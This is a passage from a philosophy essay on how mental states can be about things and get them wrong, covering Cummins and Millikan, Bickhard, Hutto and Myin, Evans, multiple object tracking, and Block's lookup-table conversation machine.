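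The problem is that someone has to choose the parts and relations. In her *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, Millikan points out that mathematicians specify these before they ask whether two structures match. Nothing specifies them for a piece of paper with ink on it. We could divide the paper into parts in indefinitely many ways, consider indefinitely many relations between them, and pair those parts with parts of the city however we liked. At the extreme, she says, any object could count as an image of any other, since each has at least one property.

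Her objection applies to the chess program. We naturally read the entry in each cell as standing for a piece on the square of the same name. But another rule could swap the cells for h7 and h8, so that each stands for the other's square, and do the same with the cells for f5 and g6. The table has the black king in the cell for h8, which by this rule means h7, and the white king in the cell for g6, which means f5. The bishop and knight stay where they were. Under this rule, the table has no error, because it describes exactly the position that the program needed.

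That rule is contrived, but other readings needn't be. Turning the whole table upside down is just as orderly as the usual reading and gives yet another position. If nothing about how the program uses its table favours one of these readings, the table is no more about a stalemate than about the other positions. Cummins separated content from use to protect the possibility of error, but Millikan objects that error also disappears without use.

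She holds that the right reading of a representation is the one that natural selection or learning has designed the consumer to follow. She finds it odd that Cummins lets a system's intended use of a representation determine its target but gives no role to how the system is built to read it. A map could then be correct even if it was upside down for the system using it and made that system break down. Otherwise she sees less disagreement than Cummins does. Both explain error as a gap between what a mechanism was supposed to produce and what it did produce, and she thinks several of their apparent differences are only in terminology.

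Cummins sometimes speaks of a representational scheme, meaning a whole system of possible representations. He needs one to distinguish forced errors from unforced ones. Someone who has never heard of voles may have to classify one as a mouse, so their error is forced. A zoologist who makes the same mistake in bad light had the right classification available, so that error is unforced. A scheme would also determine how to read the chess table, because it specifies which features stand for what. But something has to make it the program's own scheme, and according to Millikan, it is the program's own because the program is designed to use it.

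Cummins still has a good reason to resist a complete identification of content with use. A system may have a representation that contains more than it can yet extract. Galileo drew figures in which length in one direction stood for time and length in the other for velocity, so that the area stood for the distance travelled. If a body speeds up steadily from rest to 10 metres per second over 4 seconds, the figure is a right-angled triangle and the distance is

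½ × 4 × 10 = 20 metres.

If the body speeds up unevenly, the sloping side becomes a curve. The area still corresponds to the distance, but the geometry of Galileo's day had no way to compare that area with others. The figure therefore represented the distance accurately, even though its user couldn't read the distance off it. Cummins and four colleagues later used cases like this to build a general argument against Millikan's kind of theory, in *Representation and Unexploited Content* (2006).

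Yet the area corresponds to distance only because Galileo had already decided what the two lengths stood for. His use of the lengths fixed the rule for interpreting them, and that rule had consequences beyond any use he could make of it. The best way to combine what is right in both positions seems to be that content depends on how a system generally reads its representations, not on what it does with a particular one now. The chess program's table is wrong because the rest of the program, including the part that works out legal moves, reads the cell for h8 as h8. If we called the program a perfect schess player, we would have to reinterpret the rest of it too.

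This defence is strongest for a system that uses the same kind of representation in many ways. A toad's prey-catching state has far fewer uses, so it is harder to tell, without appealing to the toad's evolutionary history, whether the toad has misused the state or we have misread it. Cummins himself allows that a simple detector, which just "lights up" when its target is present, has hardly any content of its own. A worm detector and a smoke detector might light up in the same way and differ only in their functions.

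### Registering that something went wrong

Neither Cummins's account nor Millikan's requires the chess program to discover its mistake. But suppose it later compares its table with the actual board, finds the black king on a different square and rewrites two cells. That would be good evidence that the table was meant to match the board and that the program wasn't playing schess. A correction can thus show an outsider what standard a system's states have to meet. Some philosophers go further and say that a system incapable of such corrections has no representations, or none of an important kind.

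A male moth that smells a female's scent flies into the wind to find her. If it loses the scent, it flies from side to side across the wind until it finds the scent again, then turns back into the wind. It corrects its course repeatedly, but nothing in its behaviour suggests that it knows it went wrong.

Mark Bickhard, a philosopher and psychologist, thinks a system must be able to make errors that it can detect itself. Animals learn from their errors and use them to guide what they do next, so the errors must make some difference inside the animal. He thinks most theories of content can't explain how. If a frog's state means *fly* because of what happened to ancestral frogs, the frog has no access to the fact that gives the state its meaning. It also can't compare the state with the world without using its senses, and looking again only gives it another state of the same kind.

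Bickhard therefore identifies representation with anticipation. The frog's state indicates that if it flicks its tongue, certain results will follow, such as the internal changes that come with eating. The anticipation is true if those results would follow in the frog's actual surroundings. If the frog flicks its tongue and they don't follow, its nervous system can respond to the mismatch without comparing the state with a fly. Kuyumcuoğlu Tütüncüoğlu (2023), in *Implicit Definition as Unifying Logic of Mental Representation*, likens this to the axioms of geometry, understood as picking out whatever satisfies them. The frog's anticipation likewise picks out the surroundings in which it would come true, without describing them. She adds that if representations were fixed stand-ins for things, it would be hard to explain how they could become more precise as someone practises a skill.

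A failed anticipation doesn't show what was wrong, though. The frog may get no food because there was no fly, or because there was one and its tongue missed. An anticipation can also come true when an observer would say the frog made a mistake. If the frog anticipates only a mouthful, a pellet will fulfil that anticipation. On this view, a frog's errors are only as specific as the results it anticipates, so detecting errors doesn't settle exactly what a state means.

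The moth arguably passes Bickhard's test. It flies from side to side after losing a scent it was following, but not whenever the air has no scent. The loss seems to matter to the moth because it was following the scent, which is at least a primitive form of disappointed anticipation. A sceptic could say that the scent merely starts a timer, and that the side-to-side flight begins when the timer runs out. If Bickhard's test doesn't distinguish these descriptions, it is quite liberal. A gas boiler that opens its valve, detects no flame and shuts the valve again does something similar. Bickhard would exclude the boiler on the separate ground that it doesn't act to keep itself in existence.

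In *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms* (2020), Krystyna Bielecka and Marcin Miłkowski argue that a system can detect errors by checking its pieces of information against each other. It only has to respond when two of its states disagree. It doesn't need direct access to the world or a further state to interpret those two.

The heron device described earlier could have such a mechanism. Suppose the gardener puts a pressure mat beside the pond. The camera and laser indicate something more than half a metre wide on the bank, but the mat registers no weight, so the device holds back its water jet and takes another picture. It has detected an error without identifying whether the mat or the camera is at fault. It would miss an error that affected both in the same way, so agreement between its states doesn't guarantee that they are true. But people usually detect their errors through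 such conflicts too, as when someone reaches out to touch what looks like a step and finds only a shadow.

The moth probably fails this test, because losing the scent removes a piece of information without giving the moth two that conflict. It would pass if it kept a record of where the female should be and used the loss of scent to revise that record, but a simple switch between two ways of flying is enough to explain the behaviour. Bielecka and Miłkowski's demand is stricter than Bickhard's in this case, but not always. The heron device can compare its sensors without anticipating the result of any action, so it might meet their demand and still fail Bickhard's.

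### Animals that mistrust the signs

Colin Allen (1995), in *Intentionality: Natural and Artificial*, suggests that a state might count as being about something only if the system can tell the state's content from reality. He offers this as a starting point for experiments, not as a full definition. An ordinary thermostat fails this test because it cannot tell a change in temperature from someone pulling on its metal coil, which tightens or slackens the coil in the same way.

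Allen contrasts the thermostat with some vervet monkeys. Researchers put low-ranking males in a cage with an infant while its mother was in a separate compartment. The males were less aggressive to the infant when they could see her watching through clear glass than when she was behind sheet metal or a one-way mirror. Once released, the mothers attacked the males according to what they had seen, including through the mirror. After a few such experiences, males faced with a one-way mirror spent more time inspecting it than dealing with the infant.

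Allen takes this to suggest that the males could distinguish not being watched from only appearing not to be. He calls the evidence anecdotal, and he heard the report about the mirror in conversation. The males might only have learned that mirrors come before attacks. One could test this with two mirrors that looked slightly different, one with the mother behind it and the other with an empty compartment behind it. Attacks would be equally likely after both. If a male inspected only the mirror that could hide a watcher, a simple association with attacks would not explain it.

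Allen had already worked on this idea with Marc Hauser in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals* (1991). They argued that telling one kind of thing from another isn't enough for having a concept of it. The animal also needs a representation that is independent of the particular signs it uses to recognise the thing. In a later paper, Allen put the requirement in terms of error. We may reasonably credit an animal with a concept of some kind of thing if the animal:

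1. systematically tells some things of that kind from some other things
2. can detect some of its own mistakes in doing so
3. can learn to do it better as a result of detecting them.

The ants that carried live pupae smelling of dead ants to the refuse pile gave no sign of meeting more than the first condition.

Allen and Hauser proposed an experiment to test whether vervets can disregard a sign they usually trust. A mother vervet normally responds to a recording of her infant's cries. The researchers would play her such a recording after the infant had died. If she responded just as before, the sound would still control her behaviour whatever else she had learned. If she responded differently, she might be treating the infant's death as a reason to disregard the cries.

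A different response could have a simpler cause, since several days of separation might make the mother respond less or more. A fair comparison would therefore include mothers whose infants were alive but had been away for the same length of time. Even a clear difference between the two groups would be evidence about the mother's concept of death more than about her ability to find and correct an error. To show that ability, she would have to respond to the recording at first, then become harder to fool after finding no infant at the loudspeaker.

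The moth fails Allen's version of the test unless it can learn. Suppose it flies to a lure with an artificial scent, finds no female and leaves, but returns to the same kind of lure the next night. It has corrected one mistake without learning to avoid repeating it. A moth that learned to distinguish lures from females would have a much stronger claim to passing the test. But it seems too strict to conclude that the first moth's state isn't about anything. Allen and Hauser asked what it takes to have a concept, and an animal without concepts could still have states that are correct or incorrect.

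### Knowing that one can be wrong

Donald Davidson set a stricter condition than any of these in *Thought and Talk* (1975). Allen summarises him as arguing that a creature can't have beliefs unless it has the concept of belief, and can't have that concept unless it can interpret language. Davidson's reason for the first claim is that a believer must understand that it could be mistaken. This requires distinguishing how things are from how one takes them to be, which the concept of belief makes possible. His reason for the second is that this distinction becomes important when we interpret other speakers, since we often have to decide whether someone means something unusual or has the facts wrong.

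In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson supported the first part with an example about surprise. If he believes there is a coin in his pocket and finds the pocket empty, he is surprised. He says he would not be surprised unless he was aware that his belief was false, so surprise involves a belief about a belief. An animal could be startled to find a hole empty where it usually finds food, and look elsewhere, without thinking about its earlier belief.

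The kind of mechanism Bielecka and Miłkowski describe makes this step look doubtful. A system can register a conflict between an earlier state and a present one, and change its behaviour accordingly, without a further state that represents either of them as a belief. If Davidson replied that this isn't what he means by surprise, he could no longer use the fact that believers are often surprised to show that every believer has the concept of belief, because much of what we ordinarily call surprise might be of this simpler kind.

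Young children are also a problem for Davidson. In the standard experiments, children under about four usually can't say where someone with a false belief will look for a hidden toy. It would be strange to conclude that a talkative three-year-old has no beliefs about where her own toys are. A supporter of Davidson could point to other experiments in which much younger children seem, from where they look, to expect people to act on false beliefs. But if where they look is enough to show that they understand false belief, that understanding no longer seems to depend on interpreting language, and some animals might have it too.

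Davidson admitted that he could not prove that language was the only way to grasp the difference between truth and belief, but said he had no idea how else a creature could do it. The vervet inspecting the mirror may be an example of another way, since it seems to allow that the mother might be there even though it can't see her.

The moth fails Davidson's test, as does every animal without language. Davidson accepted that such animals have no beliefs, and gave the example of a dog that chases a cat towards an oak and barks up the oak after the cat has swerved into a maple. He allowed that we have no better way to explain the dog's behaviour than to say it thinks the cat is in the oak, but he denied that this makes the explanation literally true. Even if he is right, something in the dog could still be about the cat. The dog's visual system could have represented the cat as running straight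 on when it had turned, which would be an error in Cummins's sense even if the dog had no idea what an error is.

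## Is it enough to be directed at a target without identifying it?

Davidson's dog was after the cat, whatever it believed. Being after something seems simpler than having a belief about it, and by the 1940s engineers had built machines that did something similar. Some philosophers think that being after something is enough for a basic mind to be meaningfully related to the world. Others doubt that anything can be after a particular cat unless it can tell which cat that is.

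### The torpedo and the decoy

*The Birth of Cybernetics* recounts how the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War. It had to predict from an aircraft's path where the aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think about purpose. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) call active behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a goal. They define a goal as a final condition in which the system reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to "another object or event". A torpedo that seeks its target qualifies, but a clock, although designed for a purpose, doesn't, because its movement has no final condition.

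The torpedo works by negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the system's movements according to how far off it still is. Suppose a machine steers towards a lamp, and at each step it turns through *k* times the angle by which it is off course. Then

new error = (1 − *k*) × old error.

If the machine starts 20 degrees off and *k* is 0.5, the error falls to 10 degrees, then 5, then 2.5. If *k* is 2.5, the machine overshoots by 30 degrees, then by 45 in the other direction, and never settles. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed a very similar pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they carry a glass of water to their mouths, until the water spills.

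A frog's strike at a fly fits this account poorly, because it ends too quickly for any signal from the fly to correct it. Rosenblueth and colleagues classed such strikes as purposeful behaviour without feedback, but they also said that all purposeful behaviour could be considered to need feedback. Perhaps they meant only that some signal from the goal must direct the behaviour at some time, even if it arrives before the movement starts.

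Either way, the signals have to come from a goal that exists. Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that one can seek what is not there, as alchemists did when they looked for the philosopher's stone, which could supposedly turn lead into gold. The stone did not exist, so no signal from it guided them, and they could not come to stand in any relation to it. Similarly, a child may look in a cupboard for a biscuit that her brother has already eaten.

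A natural defence against this objection of Taylor's is to describe the goal more generally. A torpedo in an empty sea is seeking contact with *some* source of propeller noise, but no particular one. The child likewise wants a biscuit, and any biscuit would do.

This defence works less well when the goal is a particular thing. Rosenblueth and Wiener imagined a car following a man in order to run him down, and asked what difference it would make if the car had mechanical sense organs and controls instead of a driver. Suppose the man steps into a doorway and a stranger of the same build steps out. A driver with a grudge against the first man who now follows the stranger is following the wrong man, but if the mechanical car was built to follow whoever was in front of it, it has made no mistake.

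Decoys raise the same difficulty. Allied ships towed noisemakers to draw off torpedoes that steered by the sound of propellers. If a torpedo follows a noisemaker and blows it up, what was its target? At the end of its run it was directed at the noisemaker, as the robin was directed at the twig. The noisemaker's sound guided it, and it steered until its error was zero, so as far as feedback goes, it succeeded. We can call the result a failure only by appealing to something else, such as the fact that people built the torpedo to hit ships.

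Animals also encounter decoys. When a cuckoo's egg hatches in a reed warbler's nest, the warbler feeds the young cuckoo as it would its own chick. Nobody designed the warbler to feed warblers, so if feeding the cuckoo is a mistake, something other than a designer's intention must make it one.

### Targets without content

A warbler puts food into open mouths in its nest because natural selection favoured this behaviour in its ancestors, whose nests usually held their own young. Hutto and Myin hold in *Evolving Enactivism* (2017) that a history of this kind is enough to make an animal directed at something. They call this directedness Ur-intentionality, from the German prefix for "original". On their view, the warbler has a target but doesn't represent it as a chick or as anything else, so none of the bird's internal states are true or false.

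Hutto worked out much of this earlier with the philosopher Glenda Satne. In their account, learning as well as evolution can set an animal up to respond to some things and ignore others.

Hutto and Myin keep Millikan's idea that behaviour can fail by a biological standard, as when a warbler feeds a cuckoo instead of its own young. But they deny that such failure is the same as being false or inaccurate. A heart that stops fails at its job without getting anything wrong about the world. They also think that dropping content removes the problem of choosing between competing descriptions of the frog's or toad's prey. Evolutionary history explains why a frog responds to a range of small moving things, and if the frog represents none of them *as* anything, there is no right description to choose.

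They allow that things may look or feel a certain way to the frog, and they don't reduce it to a simple machine that gives a fixed response to each stimulus. They also accept that people have thoughts with content, but they think content depends on language and other shared practices in which people make claims.

Their best-known argument against content in simpler minds concerns covariation, which is what we have when one thing reliably varies with another. *The Emergence of Ur-Intentionality* (2024) explains it with the rings of a tree. It goes roughly as follows:

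1. The number of rings in a trunk varies reliably with the tree's age, so in one sense the rings carry information about its age.
2. A state has content only if it can be true or false, or at least accurate or inaccurate.
3. The rings don't claim that the tree is forty years old. They are simply there, and someone who knows how trees grow can work out the age from them.
4. Putting a state inside an animal doesn't change this. A brain state that varies reliably with flies does not, for that reason alone, claim anything about flies.
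5. So covariation is not content.

The argument succeeds against any theory that treats covariation as sufficient, such as the one according to which Joan's belief about the fox was true. But Millikan doesn't rely on covariation, and Shea adds a history and a use to it. Against them, Hutto and Myin have to show that function doesn't supply what covariation lacks. They argue that the match between an animal's states and its surroundings already explains why it succeeds, so calling the states true adds nothing. Burge makes the same argument about bacteria, and de Souza Filho's reply that a theory of content may consist of exactly such facts applies here too.

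Part of the disagreement may be about how much the word "content" should cover. In 1998, Hutto still thought the biological correctness of the bee's dance was enough for content. In his later account with Myin, the biology is much the same, but he no longer thinks this correctness is enough for content.

### Is this too little?

Missile guidance systems and thermostats also respond selectively to certain things. Kiverstein and Rietveld (2015), in *The Primacy of Skilled Intentionality*, conclude that a tendency to respond to a target is too minimal to explain what animals do. Hutto and Myin could answer that missiles have no evolutionary history. That would exclude missiles, but it wouldn't show that a frog with the right evolutionary history was doing anything more skilful.

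Kiverstein and Rietveld agree that there can be directedness without content. They want to base it on skill in responding to affordances, which are the possibilities for action that an environment offers to a creature with the right abilities. A girl who can't yet cycle knows that people ride bicycles, but she isn't drawn to use the pedals and handlebars until she has learned to ride. Unlike a mechanism that waits for one trigger, an animal is usually ready for several such possibilities at once, and its readiness shifts with the situation. A rabbit nibbling a carrot is already prepared to run, so when it hears a rustle in the bushes, its burrow immediately becomes more attractive than the carrot.

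The rabbit is a better model of animal life than the torpedo, but it is not clear that skill explains why responding to a decoy is a mistake. On this account, an animal feels tension when its situation is unsatisfactory and acts to reduce it. A warbler that feeds a caterpillar to a cuckoo chick has presumably reduced whatever tension the begging caused. It is coping fluently, so its skill gives us no reason to say that it has fed the wrong chick.

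O'Brien and Opie accept that there must be a weaker kind of intentionality from which the kind found in beliefs could develop, but they think contentless directedness is too weak. Their own view of representation, on which a state resembles what it represents, suggests that the problem is that a tendency to respond can only succeed or fail. If a state's structure corresponds to its object, the state can also be wrong by a certain amount in a certain direction, and this may explain the particular way in which behaviour fails.

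A 1987 experiment on rats by John O'Keefe and Andrew Speakman provides a good test. They recorded from cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. Each of these cells fires when the rat is in a particular place. The rats had to find food at the end of one arm of a cross-shaped maze, using objects around the maze to tell which arm was which. On some trials, the experimenters removed the objects before the rats could choose, so the rats had to remember which arm was which. When a rat chose the wrong arm, its cells tended to fire as they would have if that arm had been the right one. This firing therefore helped to explain why the rat went to that arm rather than another.

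Coelho Mollo (2015), in *Being clear on content*, mentions such maps among the states that fall between bare directedness and belief. He accepts that magnetic bacteria have only bare directedness. But if content requires social practices, then solitary animals, human infants and people isolated from birth have no contentful states either. He finds this implausible, since their perceptions seem to be correct or incorrect without help from anyone else. Kiverstein and Rietveld have a similar worry about denying that animals have beliefs, desires, hopes and fears.

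The implausibility alone isn't a strong objection. Hutto and Myin already know that their view has this consequence, and Coelho Mollo admits that his objection loses its force for someone who accepts their whole position. The rat's errors are a stronger objection. One possible reply is that the cells merely correspond to the maze at some times and not at others. But if the cells are working normally and the failure to correspond explains the wrong turn, Hutto and Myin seem to be denying only that we should call this failure inaccuracy. Their view is easier to defend for the warbler, since feeding a cuckoo doesn't seem to require an internal map of anything.

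Directedness and content may also belong to different things. Schlicht (2018), in *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?*, proposes that directedness belongs to whole agents, while representation belongs to their mental states and the mechanisms behind them. For example, a rat is directed at food, while a state of its brain represents the maze. Even a single cell can be directed at its surroundings, because it has to take in matter and energy to survive, and a chemical counts as food only in relation to the cell's needs. We can accept this and still use representation to explain what rats and people do. So we can separate directedness from representation, as Hutto and Myin do, without accepting their view that perception never involves representation.

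Schlicht adds that creatures without representations may be able to direct themselves only at things that exist. Thinking about centaurs probably requires representations. Taylor's objection can then help us identify representations, since seeking something that isn't there is evidence that something inside the seeker stands in for it. But the more important case seems to be a target that exists but is absent. A dog barking up an empty tree, for example, is after a cat that is somewhere else, and no signal from the cat is now reaching the dog. If the dog stays there for ten minutes, we need to explain what keeps it directed at the cat. A memory of the cat would explain this, but a lingering scent might too.

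### Can the wrong thing be the target?

Soutif and Márquez (2021), in *On Ur-intentionality*, use a dog like this, called Fido, against Hutto and Myin. When Fido goes after a cat in a tree that contains no cat, Hutto and Myin can say that his system for catching prey has failed to do what selection favoured it for. Soutif and Márquez reply that this misses the point, because the failure was perceptual. Their objection isn't decisive, because Hutto and Myin can say that Fido's senses have their own function, which is to start a chase when there is prey, and that they failed at this although nothing in them was broken.

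In another version, there is a cat in the tree. Fido usually chases Tabby, but today he has chased her twin sister Tibby. In one sense he is chasing Tibby, because she is the cat running away from him, but in another he is chasing Tabby, because he takes the cat to be Tabby. Hutto and Myin can't use the second description, since on their view a basic mind doesn't take its target to be anything. They could reply that the example assumes that Fido recognises cats as individuals.

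We could find out whether he does. Suppose Tabby always runs and Tibby always fights, and Fido has learned to leave Tibby alone. He sees Tibby from behind and gives chase, then catches her scent and stops. If he would have carried on after catching Tabby's scent, there is a good case that he had the wrong cat and discovered it. Suppose instead that he would have carried on whichever cat it was. Then he was only after a cat, and Tibby was not the wrong one. Selection can't supply a standard that would make her the wrong one, since it never favoured chasing Tabby in particular.

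Selection favoured feeding chicks because it helped warblers to raise their own young, so a cuckoo is the wrong chick to feed even if nothing in the warbler distinguishes it from the right one. A creature can therefore target the wrong thing by a standard it has no access to, but only if its history distinguishes the right target from the wrong one.

Young songbirds seem to carry a more specific internal standard. Responding to Hutto and Myin, the neuroscientist Eric Thomson described how a young bird listens to an adult's song and may then go for months without singing. It sings badly at first but gradually comes to match the song it heard. A deafened bird never manages this. Thomson thinks the bird has stored a representation of the song and compares its own singing with it. Myin answered that hearing the song had changed the bird's brain in a way specific to that song, but that the change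 did not specify the song.

Myin is right that a lasting change doesn't have to be a representation. Exercise changes a muscle, for example, but the muscle doesn't represent the exercise. The body doesn't check later movements against the muscle, though, whereas a young songbird, if Thomson's account of the learning is correct, checks its notes against the song it has stored. Two birds of the same species that heard different songs would then treat different notes as mistakes. Natural selection gave both birds the same general task of matching what they heard, but what counts as a wrong note for each depends on what it has stored.

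Such an internal standard can also be wrong. The biologist Arnon Lotem argued in 1993 that this risk may explain why birds that raise cuckoos don't learn to recognise their own chicks. A young cuckoo usually throws the other eggs out of the nest, so a first-time parent could learn what its chicks look like from the cuckoo alone. It would then reject its real chicks every year afterwards. Rejecting them would be correct by the standard the parent had learned, but a disastrous mistake by the biological one.

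### Knowing which thing one is thinking about

Evans set a much stricter standard for thought. In *The Varieties of Reference*, he defends the principle, which he attributes to Bertrand Russell, that one can't think about a thing without knowing which thing it is. He takes this to require discriminating knowledge, the ability to distinguish the thing from all others. A person may have this ability because they can see the thing now, would recognise it, or know something true of it alone.

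In Evans's main example, a man once briefly saw two identical-looking steel balls hanging from the same point and circling it. He believes the same things about both. It seems that he can't now think about just one of them, because nothing would make his thought be about that ball rather than the other.

Suppose instead that he saw the balls on different days and has forgotten one of the occasions. On a causal theory, his thought is about the ball that produced the memory he still has, just as a photograph is of whichever twin was in front of the camera. Evans rejects this "photograph model". The torpedo helps to show why a causal link might not be enough. The noisemaker causes the torpedo's course, but that doesn't mean the torpedo can identify what it is following.

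Evans also thought that someone who can think of a thing as having one property must be able to think of it as having others, which he called the generality constraint. Hutto illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Ron Chrisley. An infant may be able to represent a glass in front of it, and its mother behind it when it hears her voice, but not a glass behind it. The infant can reach for the glass it sees, but doesn't yet have an idea of the glass that it could use in other thoughts. For Evans, knowing which thing one is thinking about is part of being able to think of it as the same thing in different situations.

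Taken literally, though, the requirement is too strict. Most people could not tell a close friend from an identical twin they had never heard of, yet they can think about their friend. Evans allows for this by requiring only that people can recognise the object among things they are likely to come across. A twin on another continent would not prevent someone from thinking about their friend, but a twin in the next street might. This is sensible, but it makes what someone can think depend on who lives nearby.

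Names provide more counterexamples. Saul Kripke pointed out that many people know only that Richard Feynman was a famous physicist, which is also true of Murray Gell-Mann. They still seem to be talking about Feynman when they use his name. Evans can reply, as with the oaks and elms, that these speakers rely on other people who know which man Feynman was, and that using a name this way is not the same as having a thought of one's own about him.

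That reply isn't available for private memories. Suppose a woman remembers that a stranger once gave her directions. She wouldn't recognise him, and she has forgotten where and when it happened, but she can wonder whether he is still alive. Evans could say that she knows something true of him alone, that he is the man she is remembering. But the man who saw a steel ball could say the same about the ball, and the requirement would then exclude very little.

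### Following things without knowing which is which

A person watching something move has a different way of keeping track of it. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn studied this with a task now called multiple object tracking. In experiments he and Ron Storm reported in 1988, people watched ten identical items on a screen. Up to five flashed to mark them as targets. Then all ten moved at random, with the targets looking just like the rest. When one of the items later flashed, people had to say whether it was a target.

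They might have done this by moving their attention from one target to the next and remembering where each had been. But a target would keep moving while attention was elsewhere, and another item might come closer to its old position. The observer would then follow the wrong item. For one experiment, Pylyshyn and Storm calculated that this method would give at most about 40 per cent accuracy, even on generous assumptions about how fast attention can move. The observers were right 87 per cent of the time.

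In 2007 George Alvarez and Steven Franconeri reported that people could track up to eight items if the items moved slowly enough, but only one if they moved very fast.

To explain the results, Pylyshyn proposed that vision has a small number of "indexes" that refer to things without first describing them. He compared them to fingers, which can stay on a moving thing without giving their owner any description of it. If he is right, these results from people are the best evidence that a system can be directed at a target without identifying it.

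The philosopher Mark Rowlands argues that such directedness is impossible, because a target always has to appear in some particular way. Otherwise, he says, nothing would make a frog's response directed at a fly rather than at a brief stage in the fly's life or a part of its body. Research on tracking partly answers him. In 1999 Brian Scholl and Pylyshyn found that people could keep following items that passed behind a barrier, but did much worse if the items shrank to nothing and then grew again at the right place and time. Tracking therefore seems to be tuned to things that persist, and to the way solid objects go out of sight. Rowlands could still say that this tuning is itself a way of presenting the target.

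In later experiments, reported in *Some Puzzling Findings in Multiple Object Tracking* (2004), Pylyshyn identified each target by a number or its starting position. Afterwards, people could still pick out the targets but were poor at saying which was which. This is surprising at first, because following an item means treating it as the same thing from moment to moment, so people who follow a target ought to know its number too.

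Mix-ups between targets explain part of the result. Suppose four targets are numbered 1 to 4, and the observer confuses 2 with 3 as they pass close together. At the end the observer picks out all four targets but gives the right number for only two. Confusing 2 with a non-target instead would have lowered both scores. Pylyshyn found that people confuse two targets with each other more often than they confuse a target with a non-target, which widens the gap between the two scores.

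Todd Horowitz and colleagues found a similar gap in *Tracking Unique Objects* (2007), using cartoon animals that hid at the end of each trial. People in effect tracked between 2.3 and 3.4 animals, depending on the experiment, when they had to find all the targets, but between 1.4 and 2.6 when they had to find a particular one, such as the zebra. So people track the targets' identities to some extent, but not as well as their locations.

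These results don't refute Evans. While an item is on the screen, the observer can see it and point to it, which Evans counts as one way of knowing which thing one is thinking about. The thought *that one is a target* therefore meets his requirement. The observer often can't connect that item with the one that started in the top left-hand corner, but Evans never claimed that seeing a thing now would be enough for that.

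The unmarked items in the experiments also act as decoys. An observer who accidentally switches from a target to an unmarked item may follow it confidently to the end, because nothing about it looks wrong. It is the wrong item because it didn't flash at the start. The observer can grasp this because they understood the instructions, but the process that keeps their attention on the item doesn't signal the error.

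### When any one will do

A hawk chasing a starling in a flock may switch to another starling halfway through. If it catches the second bird, it has lost nothing, because any starling will do. It needs to stay on one bird long enough to catch it, which takes considerable skill even if the hawk doesn't know whether it is the bird it started with. An adult king penguin returning from the sea, by contrast, has to find its own chick among thousands, with no nest to mark the place, and it does so by the chick's call. Following the wrong chick, however accurately, would be no use to the penguin.

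Someone who shares Evans's concerns can accept that the hawk is directed at the starling, because his requirement applied to thoughts and he never denied that simpler perceptual states could be about the world. Hutto and Myin can accept that the penguin needs something the hawk may lack. Whether or not they call it a representation, the penguin must retain some effect of its own chick's call that makes it respond differently to other chicks.

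The two abilities also call for different experiments. To test whether an animal is directed at something, we can move the thing, hide it briefly or put something else in its path, and see whether the animal's behaviour follows it. To test whether the animal can identify the thing, we have to break the contact between them and then offer the original alongside others like it. A reed warbler would pass the first test if it reliably carried food to its chick wherever we moved the chick in the nest, but it would fail the second if it fed a cuckoo just as readily when both were begging.

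## Can behaviour settle the matter without looking inside the system?

An experimenter who moves a chick around a nest, or offers a penguin the wrong chick, is testing the bird's behaviour without examining its internal states. Such tests would be enough if any two systems that behaved alike in every circumstance also had states with the same meaning. The best-known reason to doubt this is a thought experiment about a machine that can hold a conversation.

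### A machine that looks up its replies

Philosophers have long treated conversation as good evidence of thought. As Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) recount in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Descartes accepted that a machine might utter particular words in response to particular stimuli, but denied that it could arrange words to suit the endlessly varied situations people deal with. Alan Turing later proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

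In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that could pass such a test for an hour. A large team lists every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's remarks are all sensible. The list is finite because English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed. To make the replies convincing, the team writes them as one particular person would, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next sentence, the machine keeps only the conversations that begin with the three sentences typed so far, and picks again.

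The machine can reply sensibly to anything the interrogator might type, yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He credits any wit in its replies to the programmers. He compares it with a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, but is only copying each one's moves against the other. We stop admiring him when we learn this, although his moves are as good as before. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He doesn't require one particular kind of process, and he allows that Martians could be intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours.

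His argument is about intelligence, but a similar one applies to meaning. Suppose the interrogator asks where Bertha's cat is, and the machine types that it is asleep in the kitchen. Half an hour later the interrogator asks whether anyone is in the kitchen, and the machine types that only the cat is. In a real aunt, a single memory of the cat would explain both answers, and altering it would change both. The machine has no such state. Its answers agree because the programmers made them agree, and changing the first answer on the tape would leave the second as it was. Something in the machine may stand for the conversation so far, since it keeps track of which sentences have occurred, but nothing in it stands for the cat. Someone who took Dennett's intentional stance would miss this difference, because ascribing beliefs about the cat would predict the machine's replies as accurately as the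 aunt's.

### A list too long to store

Nobody could build the machine. Block considers an estimate that English has 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes, admittedly arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, the number of possible strings is

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰,

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block points out that the programmers could save space by storing a branching tree, with only one reply to each remark. But if the interrogator types 50 of the 100 sentences, the tree still needs (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

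Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. His opponents define intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, and by that definition anything with the capacity would be intelligent, even a physically impossible machine. An opponent could add that the replies must come from a process whose resource needs don't grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block answers that this gives up the purely behavioural definition, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system.

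This is a good objection to a behavioural definition, but a weaker one to using behaviour only as evidence. A complete list of hour-long conversations would be too large to physically exist. If a system replies sensibly for an hour to whatever we type, we can therefore conclude without opening it that it isn't searching such a list.

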